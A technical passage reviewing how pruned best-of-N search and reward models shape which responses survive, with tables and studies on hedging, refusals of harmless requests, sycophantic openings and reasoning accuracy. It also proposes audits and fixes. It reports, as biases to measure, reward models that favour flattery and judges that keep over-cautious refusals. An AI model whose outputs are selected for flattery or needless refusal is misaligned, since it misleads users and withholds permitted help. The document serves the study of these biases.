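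Deeper safety training would make openings less informative, because a candidate might start to comply, then stop and refuse. If the reward model scores that opening low, pruning eliminates a response that would have ended safely. This would do little harm as long as the pool also contained candidates that refused from the start.

A larger pool is also more likely to contain a harmful response. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one candidate complies is about 11% with 120 candidates and over 99% with 5,000. Whether the user sees that response then depends almost entirely on the reward model. Best-of-5,000 without pruning has the same problem, so pruning adds to the risk only by making such a large pool practical to generate.

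### Do reward models like refusals?

What pruning favours depends on the request and the reward model. The standard tests encourage developers to favour refusals for some requests and answers for others. *RewardBench* (2024) counts the refusal as correct for dangerous or offensive requests, and always counts the answer as correct for harmless requests that merely sound alarming. Some of the refusals are just the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", so the test partly measures how reward models score very short text.

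*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a deliberately vague partial answer, and a full answer. Five reward models and GPT-4o scored them. For requests that looked harmless, the reward models generally favoured full or partial answers. When the prompt included a malicious motive, most of them favoured refusals instead.

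The models disagreed about requests that looked harmful on the surface. Two models, QRM-Gemma and Tulu, ranked the full answer first whatever the stated motive, while others ranked it lower. The full answers were supposed to stay within ethical limits, so this doesn't mean that the two models would reward dangerous instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that human labellers also disagree about refusals, which may explain some of the inconsistency. A system that pruned with Tulu could remove refusals that another reward model would keep.

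#### Refusing a harmless request

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a test built from 157 harmless prompts such as "How do I kill an enemy in a video game?" GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer to each, and then a refusal under instructions to be overcautious. A reward model passes if it scores the answer higher. Each response also has a concise version, and across all the safety prompts these versions average under 30 tokens, shorter than many first prefixes. The test is therefore fairly close to the conditions of an early cut, although both texts are complete.

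A refusal can survive a pruning round by outscoring enough of the weaker responses, even if the best answer scores higher. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example in which a judge compared four responses to a harmless request about some files. The response that used the files came first with a reward of 2.5. The refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two answers that ignored the files. A cut to the top half would have kept the refusal, even though best-of-N would have returned the good answer. This is a single example, which the paper presents as a case where the judge was too conservative.

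A one- or two-sentence refusal may also finish before the first cut, which gives it the early finisher's advantage under Speculative Rejection. The user will see it only if it outscores every surviving answer, which should be rare on a harmless prompt. The risk is greater if a developer trains on all the surviving responses.

#### Declining first and helping later

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward OpenAI designed to encourage responses that decline to give dangerous details and then offer safe alternatives. A response earns a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful, so a bare refusal scores poorly.

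At an early decision point, these two responses may look the same, because both have apologised and declined but neither has offered help yet. If the reward model scores that text as a finished response, it should give both a low reward. Pruning could then discard the helpful one, which best-of-N might have returned. This is an inference from how the reward works, because OpenAI used it for training, not pruning.

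### Warnings before an answer

A response can also open with a warning and then comply in full. For the fish tank, it might begin "Bleach is toxic to fish, so move them out first" and then explain how to dilute the bleach and rinse the tank. Such responses are hard to classify even when complete. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats them as borderline cases, because whether they count as refusals depends on the judge. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) avoids the problem by scoring refusals, disclaimers and partial compliance separately, but an ordinary reward model combines everything into one number.

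An early warning could help or hurt a candidate during pruning. If the request involves a real danger, the warning may raise the prefix reward, as in the earlier example about taking a medicine. If the request is harmless, the warning delays the answer. For example, when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, one candidate might open with two unnecessary sentences about saving files. At the first cut, that candidate may look like a lecture or the start of a refusal, while a rival has already given the command. The difference in reward could be small once both are complete.

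No study appears to have scored the same response with the warning first and with the warning last, at several lengths. This simple experiment would show whether an early warning is a front-loaded trait.

### Vague and balanced openings

The best evidence on vagueness comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used 100 questions about research on language technology. GPT-4o rewrote each response in a vague version, which touched on many aspects without detail, and a specific version of about the same length, which went deeper into one aspect. The four reward models they tested scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. The models' rankings disagreed with the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

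Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so labellers penalise them less. However, the three people who judged these pairs were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge. The instructions for the vague version also specified an overview that "sounds comprehensive", so the reward models may have rewarded breadth of coverage more than lack of detail.

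That distinction matters for pruning because breadth takes space. An overview of eight aspects may have reached only one of them by the first cut, so its advantage would come later. An opening such as "This is a multifaceted area" might earn no reward by itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote whole responses, so their experiment can't separate the effect of breadth from that of a non-committal opening. The single-token experiment described earlier, where "depends" scored well, gives a slight hint that non-committal openings are favoured.

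Other evidence suggests the opposite. Zheng and colleagues tested four kinds of response that stop short of a full answer. Reward models often ranked the deliberately vague partial answers last, although the study's 480 participants liked them best. This ranking is compatible with the earlier evidence if reward models give high scores to vagueness that looks thorough and low scores to vagueness that looks evasive. A balanced preamble such as "There are good arguments on both sides" could look thorough or evasive, and nobody seems to have tested one on its own.

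### The likely direction of each effect

Pruning with current reward models probably disfavours openings that express doubt, the opposite of the original suspicion. For the other openings, the direction of the effect depends on the request or is unknown. The third column compares pruning with best-of-N on the same candidate pool and reward model.

| Opening | Effect on reward | Likely extra effect of pruning | Evidence |
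|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of doubt | Usually lowers it | Fewer hedged responses | Consistent across five reward models, but only for one-sentence answers |
| Direct answer | Usually raises it | More direct responses, including wrong ones | The same tests |
| Emphatic certainty | Lower than a plain statement | Unknown | One reward model |
| Refusal of a harmful request | Usually raises it, but reward models disagree | Small, since the refusal shows both early and late | Good on how early refusals appear, mixed on their reward |
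| Refusal of a harmless request | Usually lowers it | Small, though refusals may last longer in the pool | Some for complete responses, none for prefixes |
| Warning, then an answer | Depends on the danger | Could go either way | No direct test |
| Vague or balanced preamble | Unclear | Unknown | Conflicting results on whole responses |

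## What has pruned search been seen to keep?

Most experiments with pruned search measure the quality of the final answers but not their other characteristics. For open-ended chat, a judge compares the responses. For mathematics and science, researchers count correct answers, which shows whether correct candidates survive pruning more often than wrong ones.

### Chat responses that win with a judge

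Sun and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM to select responses from three language models, either by best-of-N or by Speculative Rejection with a rejection rate of 0.5. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each selected response with the best-of-120 response to the same prompt. Each cell below gives the raw win rate, followed by the win rate corrected for the judge's preference for longer text.

| Language model | Best-of-480 | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
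|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.28% / 61.84% | 76.13% / 77.21% | 69.42% / 73.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.90% / 59.93% | 59.19% / 57.91% | 73.60% / 77.91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.49% / 53.11% | 53.36% / 54.01% | 55.50% / 58.80% |
| Average | 56.89% / 58.29% | 62.89% / 63.04% | 66.17% / 70.01% |

On average, pruning did better than best-of-3,840, but results differed between models. Pruning was almost 7 points behind on the raw rate with Mistral-7B and 14 points ahead with Llama-3-8B.

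The Llama-3-8B result is odd, because pruning can't yield a higher final reward than best-of-N on the same pool. A somewhat larger pool doesn't explain it, since going from 480 to 3,840 candidates barely changed best-of-N's win rate with this model. Perhaps the early cuts removed responses that ArmoRM overrates and GPT-4-Turbo rates poorly, or the two methods' different software may have produced different text. Running best-of-N on the pruning engine would help separate these explanations.

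Correcting for length raised pruning's win rate by 3 to 4 points with every language model. If pruning had won by keeping long responses that the judge scored higher for their length, the correction would have lowered the rate. This is evidence against a simple preference for length, but the correction doesn't adjust for praise, agreement or a confident tone.

GPT-4-Turbo was the only judge, and its preferences may overlap with the reward model's. GPT-4 labeled some public preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, other language models used as judges preferred sycophantic rewrites more often than people did. Suppose pruning raised the share of flattering responses from 30% to 50%, and the judge chose a flattering response over an equally good plain one 80% of the time. Pruning would then win 56% of comparisons even if its responses were no better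 in substance.

### Do early mistakes last?

In reasoning, pruning can help only if a bad start usually leads to a wrong answer. Liao, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), using 60 questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They sampled 64 traces per question from each of two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, made the model answer from that step alone, and counted the step as wrong if the answer was wrong.

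With the 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 40% lower on average after a wrong first step. The correlation between a correct first answer and a correct final answer was 0.60. Part of this correlation could come from difficulty, since a hard question makes both answers more likely to be wrong. But when Liao and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty, accuracy was still lower after a wrong first step, by 43% in the hardest group and 33% in the easiest.

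In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues changed the first step directly. They took the conclusion of a correct trace, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its first step. In an altered version, they also changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it remained. Accuracy was 94.8% after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one with the first model, and 71.4% and 37.0% with the second. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the error caused the drop in accuracy.

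Still, both models sometimes recovered from the planted error. The size of the effect also varies by test. On a benchmark of questions paired with faulty first steps, Liao and colleagues found that performance fell by at most 11.4% across eight models. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a smaller model's errors often appeared early and spread through steps that each looked coherent, but that a new continuation from the same point sometimes reached the right answer.

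### Overconfident early scores

A process reward model may not detect early mistakes, even if they last. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored the first 1,000 tokens of solutions to 128 competition problems and compared the scores with estimates of how often each solution would end correctly. The scores were consistently too high.

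Uniformly inflated scores wouldn't affect a cut based on rank, but Giannone and colleagues studied particle filtering, which depends more on the size of the scores. It draws the next round's candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, and can pick the same one several times. Exaggerated differences between scores can therefore fill the pool with copies of a few candidates.

A standard measure of this crowding is the effective sample size,

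$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is candidate $i$'s probability on each draw. With 32 equally likely candidates, it is 32. If one candidate has half the probability and the others share the rest equally, it falls to about 3.9. Giannone and colleagues call the result premature exploitation, because the search commits to a few paths before the scores contain enough information to justify it. Runs with a larger effective sample size also tended to be more accurate. That correlation alone doesn't prove that crowding caused the errors, but a version of the search designed to prevent crowding was more accurate in six of eight settings.

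These results are compatible with those on early mistakes, because an opening can strongly affect the outcome even if the reward model scores it inaccurately. Whether pruning helps depends on how well the scorer identifies the better openings.

### One cut compared with random choice

Bi and colleagues tested this in the experiment that cuts 64 reasoning traces to 8 after 2,048 tokens. They compared the average accuracy of the 8 survivors with that of all 64 traces. Choosing 8 traces at random would leave the average unchanged in expectation, so a useful signal has to raise it. They tried four kinds of signal:

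- Text similarity removes traces that closely resemble others.
- A separate process reward model scores each prefix. This is the pruning method that Liao and colleagues proposed, which uses the score of the last step in the prefix.
- The language model's confidence comes from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote.
- A trained scorer uses the language model's internal activations to predict how often continuations of a prefix will be correct.

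The tests ran four language models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, on four mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The process reward model was specialised for mathematics, so it has no science results. The third column of figures is an unweighted average over settings, where a setting is one language model on one set of questions.

| Signal | Settings | Settings below the random baseline | Average change in accuracy | AIME 2024, smallest model (baseline 30.10%) |
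|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 20 | 11 | −0.6 points | 26.25% |
| Process reward model | 16 | 8 | +0.2 points | 32.50% |
| Model's confidence | 20 | 6 | +0.8 points | 32.92% |
| Trained scorer | 20 | 0 | +5.2 points | 37.92% |

The process reward model did hardly better than chance. Liao and colleagues had reported that their method maintained accuracy with up to 70% less computation, but they measured the accuracy of a majority vote. A vote among 16 traces may give the same answer as a vote among 64 even if the 16 were chosen no better than randomly, so the average accuracy of the chosen traces is a more direct test of the selection.

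Many of the smaller differences could be luck. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so eight surviving responses per question give 240 answers, and the accuracy of a random selection would vary with a standard deviation of up to about 3 points. The fall to 26.25% is only slightly larger than that. The trained scorer beat the baseline in every setting, so its result is much less likely to be luck.

Pruning by text similarity may do badly because it is meant to keep varied traces. If correct traces resemble one another more than wrong ones do, removing near-duplicates removes more correct traces.

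The survival formula from earlier shows roughly how selective these cuts are. For the smallest model on AIME 2024, pruning with the trained scorer raised the odds that a trace was correct by a factor of about 1.4, so a correct trace in the combined pool was about 1.4 times as likely to survive as a wrong one. With text similarity, it was about 0.8 times as likely. The effect must be stronger on questions with a mixture of right and wrong traces, since pruning can't change the accuracy on a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

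The trained scorer helped most on the science questions, raising the smallest model's accuracy from 33.08% to 48.42%. Solutions to these questions averaged about 8,600 tokens, compared with 12,200 for AIME 2024, so the cut came proportionally later. The scorer also helped on logic puzzles, which weren't in the scorer's training data, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.73% to 77.23%.

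#### Better training or better access?

The trained scorer had two advantages over the process reward model. It was trained on the measured success of continuations, and it could use the language model's internal activations. Bi and colleagues retrained the process reward model on the scorer's data to separate the effects of these two advantages.

On AIME 2024 with the smallest language model, retraining raised the survivors' accuracy from 32.50% to 37.50%, almost matching the trained scorer's 37.92%. The training data mattered less across all 16 mathematics settings, where retraining increased the average gain over random choice from 0.2 to 1.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the trained scorer. The retrained model still did worse than random choice in four settings.

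A prefix contains useful information about whether the trace will succeed, but this information is easier to extract with the language model's own activations. This matters for pruning with preference reward models, which don't have access to those activations.

#### Evidence on early answers

Bi and colleagues also plotted the trained scorer's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier token. In a high-scoring trace, much of the attention went to words that mark a change of direction, such as "don't". In a low-scoring trace, attention went early to the answer "B", and little went to such words. Bi and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for premature closure, or settling on an answer before completing the reasoning.

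If this is right, the scorer penalizes early verdicts, one of the front-loaded traits suspected in chat. But the evidence is weak, because the main analysis shows only one trace of each kind, and attention to a token doesn't reveal whether it raised or lowered the score. The trace that settled on "B" may have scored low for some other reason. A better test would be to insert an early answer into many traces, leave the rest of each trace unchanged, and see whether the scores fall.

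### Pruning for probable text

Language models assign a probability to each token they generate, so their confidence is a convenient score for pruning. Perplexity expresses that confidence as the effective number of equally likely choices per token, and it is lower for more predictable text.

Speculative Rejection is good at finding predictable text. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the average log-probability of the tokens. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the pruned search returned text with a perplexity of 1.887, compared with 2.318 for best-of-3,840. The two methods were nearly equal with the other two models. The test didn't measure the quality of the responses, so it shows only that pruning optimised the chosen score.

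Dalal and colleagues tested whether selecting predictable text leads to correct answers. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The narrowest search generated one continuation at each step and made no selection. The widest kept 4 of up to 16 candidates at each step. They ran it once with perplexity as the score and once with a process reward model:

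| Language model | Perplexity: no selection → widest search | Process reward model: no selection → widest search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Selecting by perplexity lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's about the same. Selecting by the process reward model, with the same search procedure, raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors are as large as 3.7 points, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the contrast appears in all three models. The baseline is a search without selection, so the gains don't show that eliminating candidates early works better than scoring complete responses.

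In one biology problem, the search kept a wrong path that scored −3.0405 and dropped a correct one that scored −3.0496. The top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of the 2,770 selections for biology.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 cases in which the wide search was wrong and the search without selection was right. The wrong path consistently had the higher score, but a search that maximises a score will usually return a higher-scoring path whether it is right or wrong. These cases illustrate the errors, but the overall fall in accuracy is better evidence that perplexity was misleading.

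#### Confidence works better with a vote

Confidence did better in DeepConf, which stops reasoning traces when the language model's confidence falls too low and takes a majority vote among the rest. *DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DeepConf's published results for three reasoning models. The stricter version of DeepConf used 53 to 81% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 complete traces. Accuracy rose in six of eight settings and fell in two, with changes from −1.0 to +5.8 points.

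The final vote may explain much of the difference from the beam search. If DeepConf keeps a confident but wrong trace, that trace gets only one vote, while a beam search may build its whole answer on it. The methods also used different language models and measured confidence differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote. A chat system that returns a single response doesn't have the protection of a vote, because open-ended responses don't have a common answer to vote on.

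### Pruning for variety

Tu and colleagues' method removes traces that seem likely to reach the same answer. For most of the reasoning models they checked, more than 80% of pairs of traces for a problem ended in the same answer, so finishing both was largely a waste. A trained judge predicts from two unfinished traces whether their answers will match. The system uses these predictions to group the traces, finishes up to 20 from the largest group and takes a vote.

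On AIME 2025, pruning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 80% to 90% while using 91.4% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 traces. On GPQA with a smaller DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 63.1%.

A harsher version of pruning can lose correct answers. Tu and colleagues kept just one trace from each group and checked whether any survivor was correct. When they lowered the similarity needed to group two traces, the share of AIME 2025 problems with a correct survivor fell from 96.7% to 70%, or from 29 problems to 21. The version with a vote solved 27 at the same setting, so for at least six problems, correct traces existed but the harsher version kept none of them. The judge had apparently grouped correct and incorrect traces together, and the survivor was incorrect. On AIME 2024, the share stayed at 93.3%, so the loss depends on the questions.

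### Repeated cuts during a solution

Cheshmi and colleagues compared their early cuts, made 32, 64 or 128 tokens into each reasoning step, with ordinary guided search, which completes every candidate step before it keeps the top quarter. The table shows searches with 64 candidates and the larger of their two reward models, MathShepherd:

| Benchmark | Language model | Accuracy with cuts after full steps | Accuracy with cuts after 128 tokens | Computation saved |
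|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.4% | 51.3% | 31% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 66.1% | 64% |
| SAT-MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 43.1% | 40.6% | 43% |
| SAT-MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | 51.4% | 56.8% | 58% |

The effect of early rejection on accuracy depends on the language model, although Cheshmi and colleagues say the savings come without a loss of accuracy. Across both benchmarks, all search sizes and all prefix lengths, early rejection lowered Llama's accuracy in all 45 comparisons and raised Qwen's in 38 of 45. Llama's largest loss was 8.1 points, in a search with four candidates.

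They attribute the difference to writing style. Qwen tends to write long, exploratory solutions, while Llama's are shorter and more predictable, and they think early rejection helps Qwen by freeing space for other attempts. But both versions of the search keep the same number of candidates at each step, so this can't be the whole explanation. For Qwen, scores on partial steps must often have been a better guide than scores on complete ones. This may be partly because comparing candidates at a fixed token count removes any preference for longer steps, but the experiment didn't test that.

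For Qwen on MATH-500, cutting after 128 tokens used 45% less computation than cutting after 32, even though every candidate generated more tokens before the cut. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that weak candidates tend to ramble and that the later cut lets fewer of them through. If so, the later cut kept shorter solutions.

Repeated cuts also give the search more chances to lose the correct path. If each cut had a 3% chance of removing every candidate that could still succeed, the chance of losing them all within 20 cuts would be 46%. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. The paper attributes the risk at each cut to the same selection for lucky scoring errors that Dalal and colleagues analysed.

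### Guided search compared with best-of-N

Joo and Klabjan also ran one of the few direct comparisons of guided search with best-of-N under the same reward model. Their search keeps the top quarter of the unfinished solutions at each step and generates four continuations of each. They tested two language models on four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 or 64 candidates.

| Candidates | Guided search more accurate | Equal | Best-of-N more accurate |
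|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 setting | 1 setting | 6 settings |
| 64 | 4 settings | 1 setting | 3 settings |

Early selection did worse than best-of-N mainly in the smaller searches, which kept only four partial solutions after each cut. On MATH-500 with 16 candidates, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 72.4% with early selection and 75.2% with best-of-N. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, at 8.9% against 16.7%, but those scores represent only 8 and 15 correct answers, each out of 90 attempts.

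Unlike Speculative Rejection, this search replaces the candidates it removes with new branches from the survivors. The final candidates therefore share long openings, and a mistake in one opening can affect many of them. When Joo and Klabjan also required the survivors to differ from one another, guided search matched or beat best-of-N in all 16 settings. This suggests that much of the loss came from keeping candidates that were too similar, rather than from early selection itself.

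Particle filtering did slightly better than best-of-N in tests by Giannone and colleagues, even without their correction. It was ahead in seven of eight settings, though never by more than about 3 of 128 problems, and the best-of-N runs scored whole solutions instead of individual steps. Particle filtering draws survivors at random, so a low-scoring opening that a fixed cutoff would eliminate still has some chance of continuing.

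## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

After pruning, the logs contain a prefix reward for every candidate but a final reward only for those that finished, so we can't tell from them whether a pruned candidate would have scored higher than the response the user received.

The missing scores also distort statistics about the candidates that finish. Suppose prefix and final rewards correlate at 0.5 in the whole pool, and one cut keeps the quarter with the highest prefix rewards. In the normal model used earlier, the correlation among the survivors is only about 0.27, because their prefix rewards cover a narrower range. A developer relying on this figure would underestimate how well the prefix reward predicts the final reward, and still wouldn't know what kinds of response it removes.

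The surrogacy check described earlier, which matches candidates by prefix reward, works with ordinary logs because matched candidates had the same chance of passing the last cut. But it covers only scores above the last cutoff, and earlier cuts eliminate most of the pool.

### Finish every candidate and replay the cuts

The cleanest way to measure the bias is to finish every candidate for a sample of prompts and save its reward at each decision point and at the end. Since independently sampled candidates don't affect one another, a developer can then replay any pruning rule on the saved scores without generating more text. The developer can compare the responses that best-of-N, prefix pruning, and random pruning return from the same pool, with random pruning stopping as many candidates as prefix pruning does.

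Random pruning is a useful baseline because any cut leaves fewer finished responses to choose from. Keeping 25 of 100 candidates at random and returning the best is equivalent to best-of-25. Bi and colleagues use this baseline for accuracy, and it works equally well for traits. The table adds random pruning to the earlier invented example, in which 30% of candidates have the trait and one cut keeps the top quarter of 100.

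| When the trait helps | Random pruning | Prefix pruning | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late | 53% | 61% | 60% |
| Early only | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Late only | 53% | 55% | 60% |

In the last row, prefix pruning returns slightly more late traits than chance would. It returns fewer than best-of-100 because fewer candidates are finished. Without the random column, a reader could wrongly conclude that prefix scores work against late traits.

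Using the same pool for every method also means the audit needs far fewer prompts. In the early-only case, pruning returns the same response as best-of-N for roughly three quarters of prompts, and only the rest can contribute to a difference. An 80% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level would take about 330 prompts, or 33,000 finished responses. If each method ran on its own prompts, each would need almost 1,400 prompts.

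Finishing all 5,000 candidates is impractical, but a system can finish a random sample of those it would normally stop. If Speculative Rejection would stop 4,880 candidates and keep 120, finishing 2% of the stopped ones adds about 98 responses, each representing 50 stopped candidates. Over many prompts, the sample shows how many stopped candidates would have beaten the returned response, and how many of those opened bluntly or slowly. It rarely includes the best stopped candidate, so it is a poor guide to what best-of-5,000 would have returned.

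Someone also has to label the traits, preferably without knowing which method returned which response. They should label the opening and the whole response separately, because a response can agree with the user at first and correct them later.

### Swap only the opening sentence

An audit can show that pruning returns more praise without showing that the praise caused those candidates to survive. Candidates that praise the user may also tend to explain things more clearly in their first paragraph. A paired test rules this out by varying only the praise.

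Take a finished response and write two versions of its first sentence, one with praise and one neutral. Attach each to the same remaining text, cut both at several lengths, and score them. If $o_1$ is the opener under test, $o_0$ the neutral one and $s^{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the shared text, the effect is

$$\Delta_k=\frac{r(X,\,o_1 s^{\le k})-r(X,\,o_0 s^{\le k})}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of ordinary candidates' scores for that prompt at about that length. Praise is front-loaded if $\Delta_k$ is larger early on than at the end. Dividing by the spread matters because a constant bonus affects the ranking less as scores spread out.

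Pruning compares candidates at the same token count, so a long opener also displaces part of the answer. A 15-token compliment leaves 33 tokens of substance in a 48-token prefix. The test therefore needs a second version, in which both texts have the same total length. The first version measures how the opener's words alone affect the reward, while the second also includes the effect of losing the text they displace, as happens when candidates are pruned.

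The closest published experiments, Fein and colleagues' hedging test and Li and colleagues' planted opener, scored only complete responses. Either could be extended to several prefix lengths without generating new responses. Testing 200 responses with four openers at five lengths would take 4,000 reward-model scores, which is very little computation.

The swap test doesn't measure how an opener changes what the language model writes next. Attaching "You're right" to a correction may produce a text that no model would write, and a developer would learn little about real candidates from its score. The audit includes the effect on later text, so it is worth running both tests.

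### Train the scorer to forecast

The most direct remedy is to replace the prefix reward with an estimate of prefix value, the average final reward over possible continuations. Bi and colleagues trained the scorer in their pruning experiments this way, using the correctness of the answer as the final reward instead of a preference reward. They had the language model write 32 continuations of each prefix and used the fraction that ended in a correct answer as the label. They left out problems that the model almost always or almost never solved, since prefixes of those problems teach the scorer little.

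Labels based on 32 continuations gave only slightly better results than labels based on one. On AIME 2024, a majority vote among the survivors was right on 53.33% of questions with 32 continuations and 46.67% with one, a difference of two questions out of 30. The survivors' average accuracy was 36.67% with 32 continuations and 35.42% with one. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the vote got one more question right with 32 continuations.

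One would expect a small difference. For a prefix that succeeds half the time, one continuation gives a label of 0 or 1, while 32 give a label typically within 9 percentage points of 50%. But single-continuation labels are also right on average, so a scorer trained on enough different prefixes should learn much the same thing from either kind of label. For a fixed budget, labeling more prefixes may be better than labeling each one more precisely.

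Producing the labels took 38 to 76 hours on eight H100 GPUs, depending on the language model. Each model needs its own labels because a prefix's value depends on which model completes it. However, a check with the scorer added only 0.59% to the running time, compared with 3.37% for a separate reward model, which has to process the text again.

Nobody seems to have tested this recipe for pruning chat responses with a preference reward. The change is simple in principle, since the label becomes the mean final reward of the continuations. Chat responses of 500 tokens would also take far less compute to continue than mathematical solutions of 12,000. But Speculative Rejection cuts at lengths that aren't set in advance, so the training prefixes would have to cover a range of lengths, whereas Bi and colleagues trained for a single length.

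#### Tying each step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, take a different route called conditional reward modelling. Their model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ of a solution contains the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The score of a prefix is the probability that no such error has occurred:

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr).$$

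At the last step, the step score is the probability that the answer is correct. Training uses the correctness of the final answer and the position of the first error, so the step scores have to be consistent with the outcome.

Before the last step, $S(t)$ does not measure prefix value, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the chance of reaching the right answer. A solution with no mistakes so far scores close to 1 even if the hardest part lies ahead. This may be an advantage for pruning, because the score does not penalize a slow but sound opening for not having reached its conclusion.

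In beam search with 100 samples on MATH-500, a small Qwen model reached 63.0% accuracy with the method and 58.8% with the next best scorer. A Llama model reached 41.0% with the method and 41.3% with the best alternative.

The score can only fall, so it cannot recognise a solution that recovers from a mistake. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, add a repair probability. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$ the chance that it repairs unsound reasoning, then

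$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t .$$

Suppose a solution's score has fallen to 0.3, and the next step has a 5% chance of doing damage and an 80% chance of fixing the error. The score rises to about 0.85, whereas it would fall to 0.29 if the step couldn't fix errors.

Repair raised beam search accuracy by 3.3 points, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, where the full method reached 72.2%. A much simpler scorer, trained to predict the final outcome from every step, reached 70.0%. This is essentially value training with one continuation per prefix, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the more elaborate design. Both of these step-by-step methods also treat a response as either right or wrong, and it isn't obvious what a "first fatal error" would be in advice about a quarrel.

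#### What a perfect forecast would leave

If the scorer measured prefix value exactly, no visible trait could be front-loaded relative to that value. Two prefixes with the same value have the same expected final reward by definition, however they begin, so the surrogacy condition from bandit theory holds. In the mortgage example, the calculation would rank above the praise.

Even a perfect forecast of the final reward would include the reward model's errors on finished responses. If flattery raises the final reward, it also raises prefix value, so pruning would favour it much as best-of-N does.

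An average also hides rare successes, as in the earlier comparison between a prefix that always finishes at 5 and one that finishes at 9 a fifth of the time and at 3 otherwise. Cutting by exact prefix value would favour predictable openings over uneven ones. One response to this is to average a quantity that gives more weight to high rewards:

$$V_\beta(X,Y^{\le k})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta r(X,Y)}\mid X,Y^{\le k}\bigr].$$

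With $\beta=1$, this tilted value is about 148 for the steady prefix and 1,637 for the uneven one, so the order reverses. With $\beta=0.1$, the steady prefix stays ahead. The developer therefore has to decide how much a small chance of an excellent response is worth.

### Cut later, or leave something to chance

Cutting candidates later reduces the bias without a new scorer, but on a fixed GPU it requires starting with fewer candidates. Starting with 1,250 instead of 5,000 moves the first halving from 2.4% to 9.6% of the maximum length. Under the square-root model, this raises the best candidate's chance of surviving that halving from 72% to about 86%, but the best candidate in the smaller pool is on average about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the best in the larger one.

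Bi and colleagues measured what share of candidate responses to keep when their trained scorer ranks them by prefix. On AIME 2024, with prefixes of 2,048 tokens, the best share fell from about a half to a quarter as the computing budget grew. With prefixes of 4,096 tokens, it was between a sixth and an eighth, so the scorer could eliminate more candidates when prefixes were longer. The formula they fitted to these results is based on only one small language model and two benchmarks. With a preference reward that scores prefixes less accurately, the best share would presumably be larger.

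Eliminating fewer candidates also reduces the bias from a single round. In the running example, keeping the top half of the pool raises the share of candidates with praise from 30% to 38%, while keeping only the top quarter raises it to 44%. The advantage of the smaller cut lasts only if later scores contain new information.

#### Random survivors

A system can reserve a few places for candidates that it would otherwise stop. Suppose 25 of 100 candidates continue, 20 because of their scores and 5 drawn at random from the other 80. This protects an excellent candidate with a poor opening only weakly, raising its chance of surviving from zero to about 6%. The reserved places are more useful as a permanent audit, because they provide final rewards for the kind of candidate that pruning removes. For the audit to work, the random survivors must also be exempt from later cuts. They displace five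 candidates whose prefix rewards were only just high enough to continue.

#### Resampling

Particle filtering makes the whole elimination step random, for instance by drawing the next round's candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\beta X}$, where $X$ is the prefix reward.

This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If $\beta$ is 1 per standard deviation, a praise bonus of half a standard deviation multiplies the odds of praise by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. The share of responses with praise rises from 30% to 41%, which is only slightly below the share after a cut to the top quarter.

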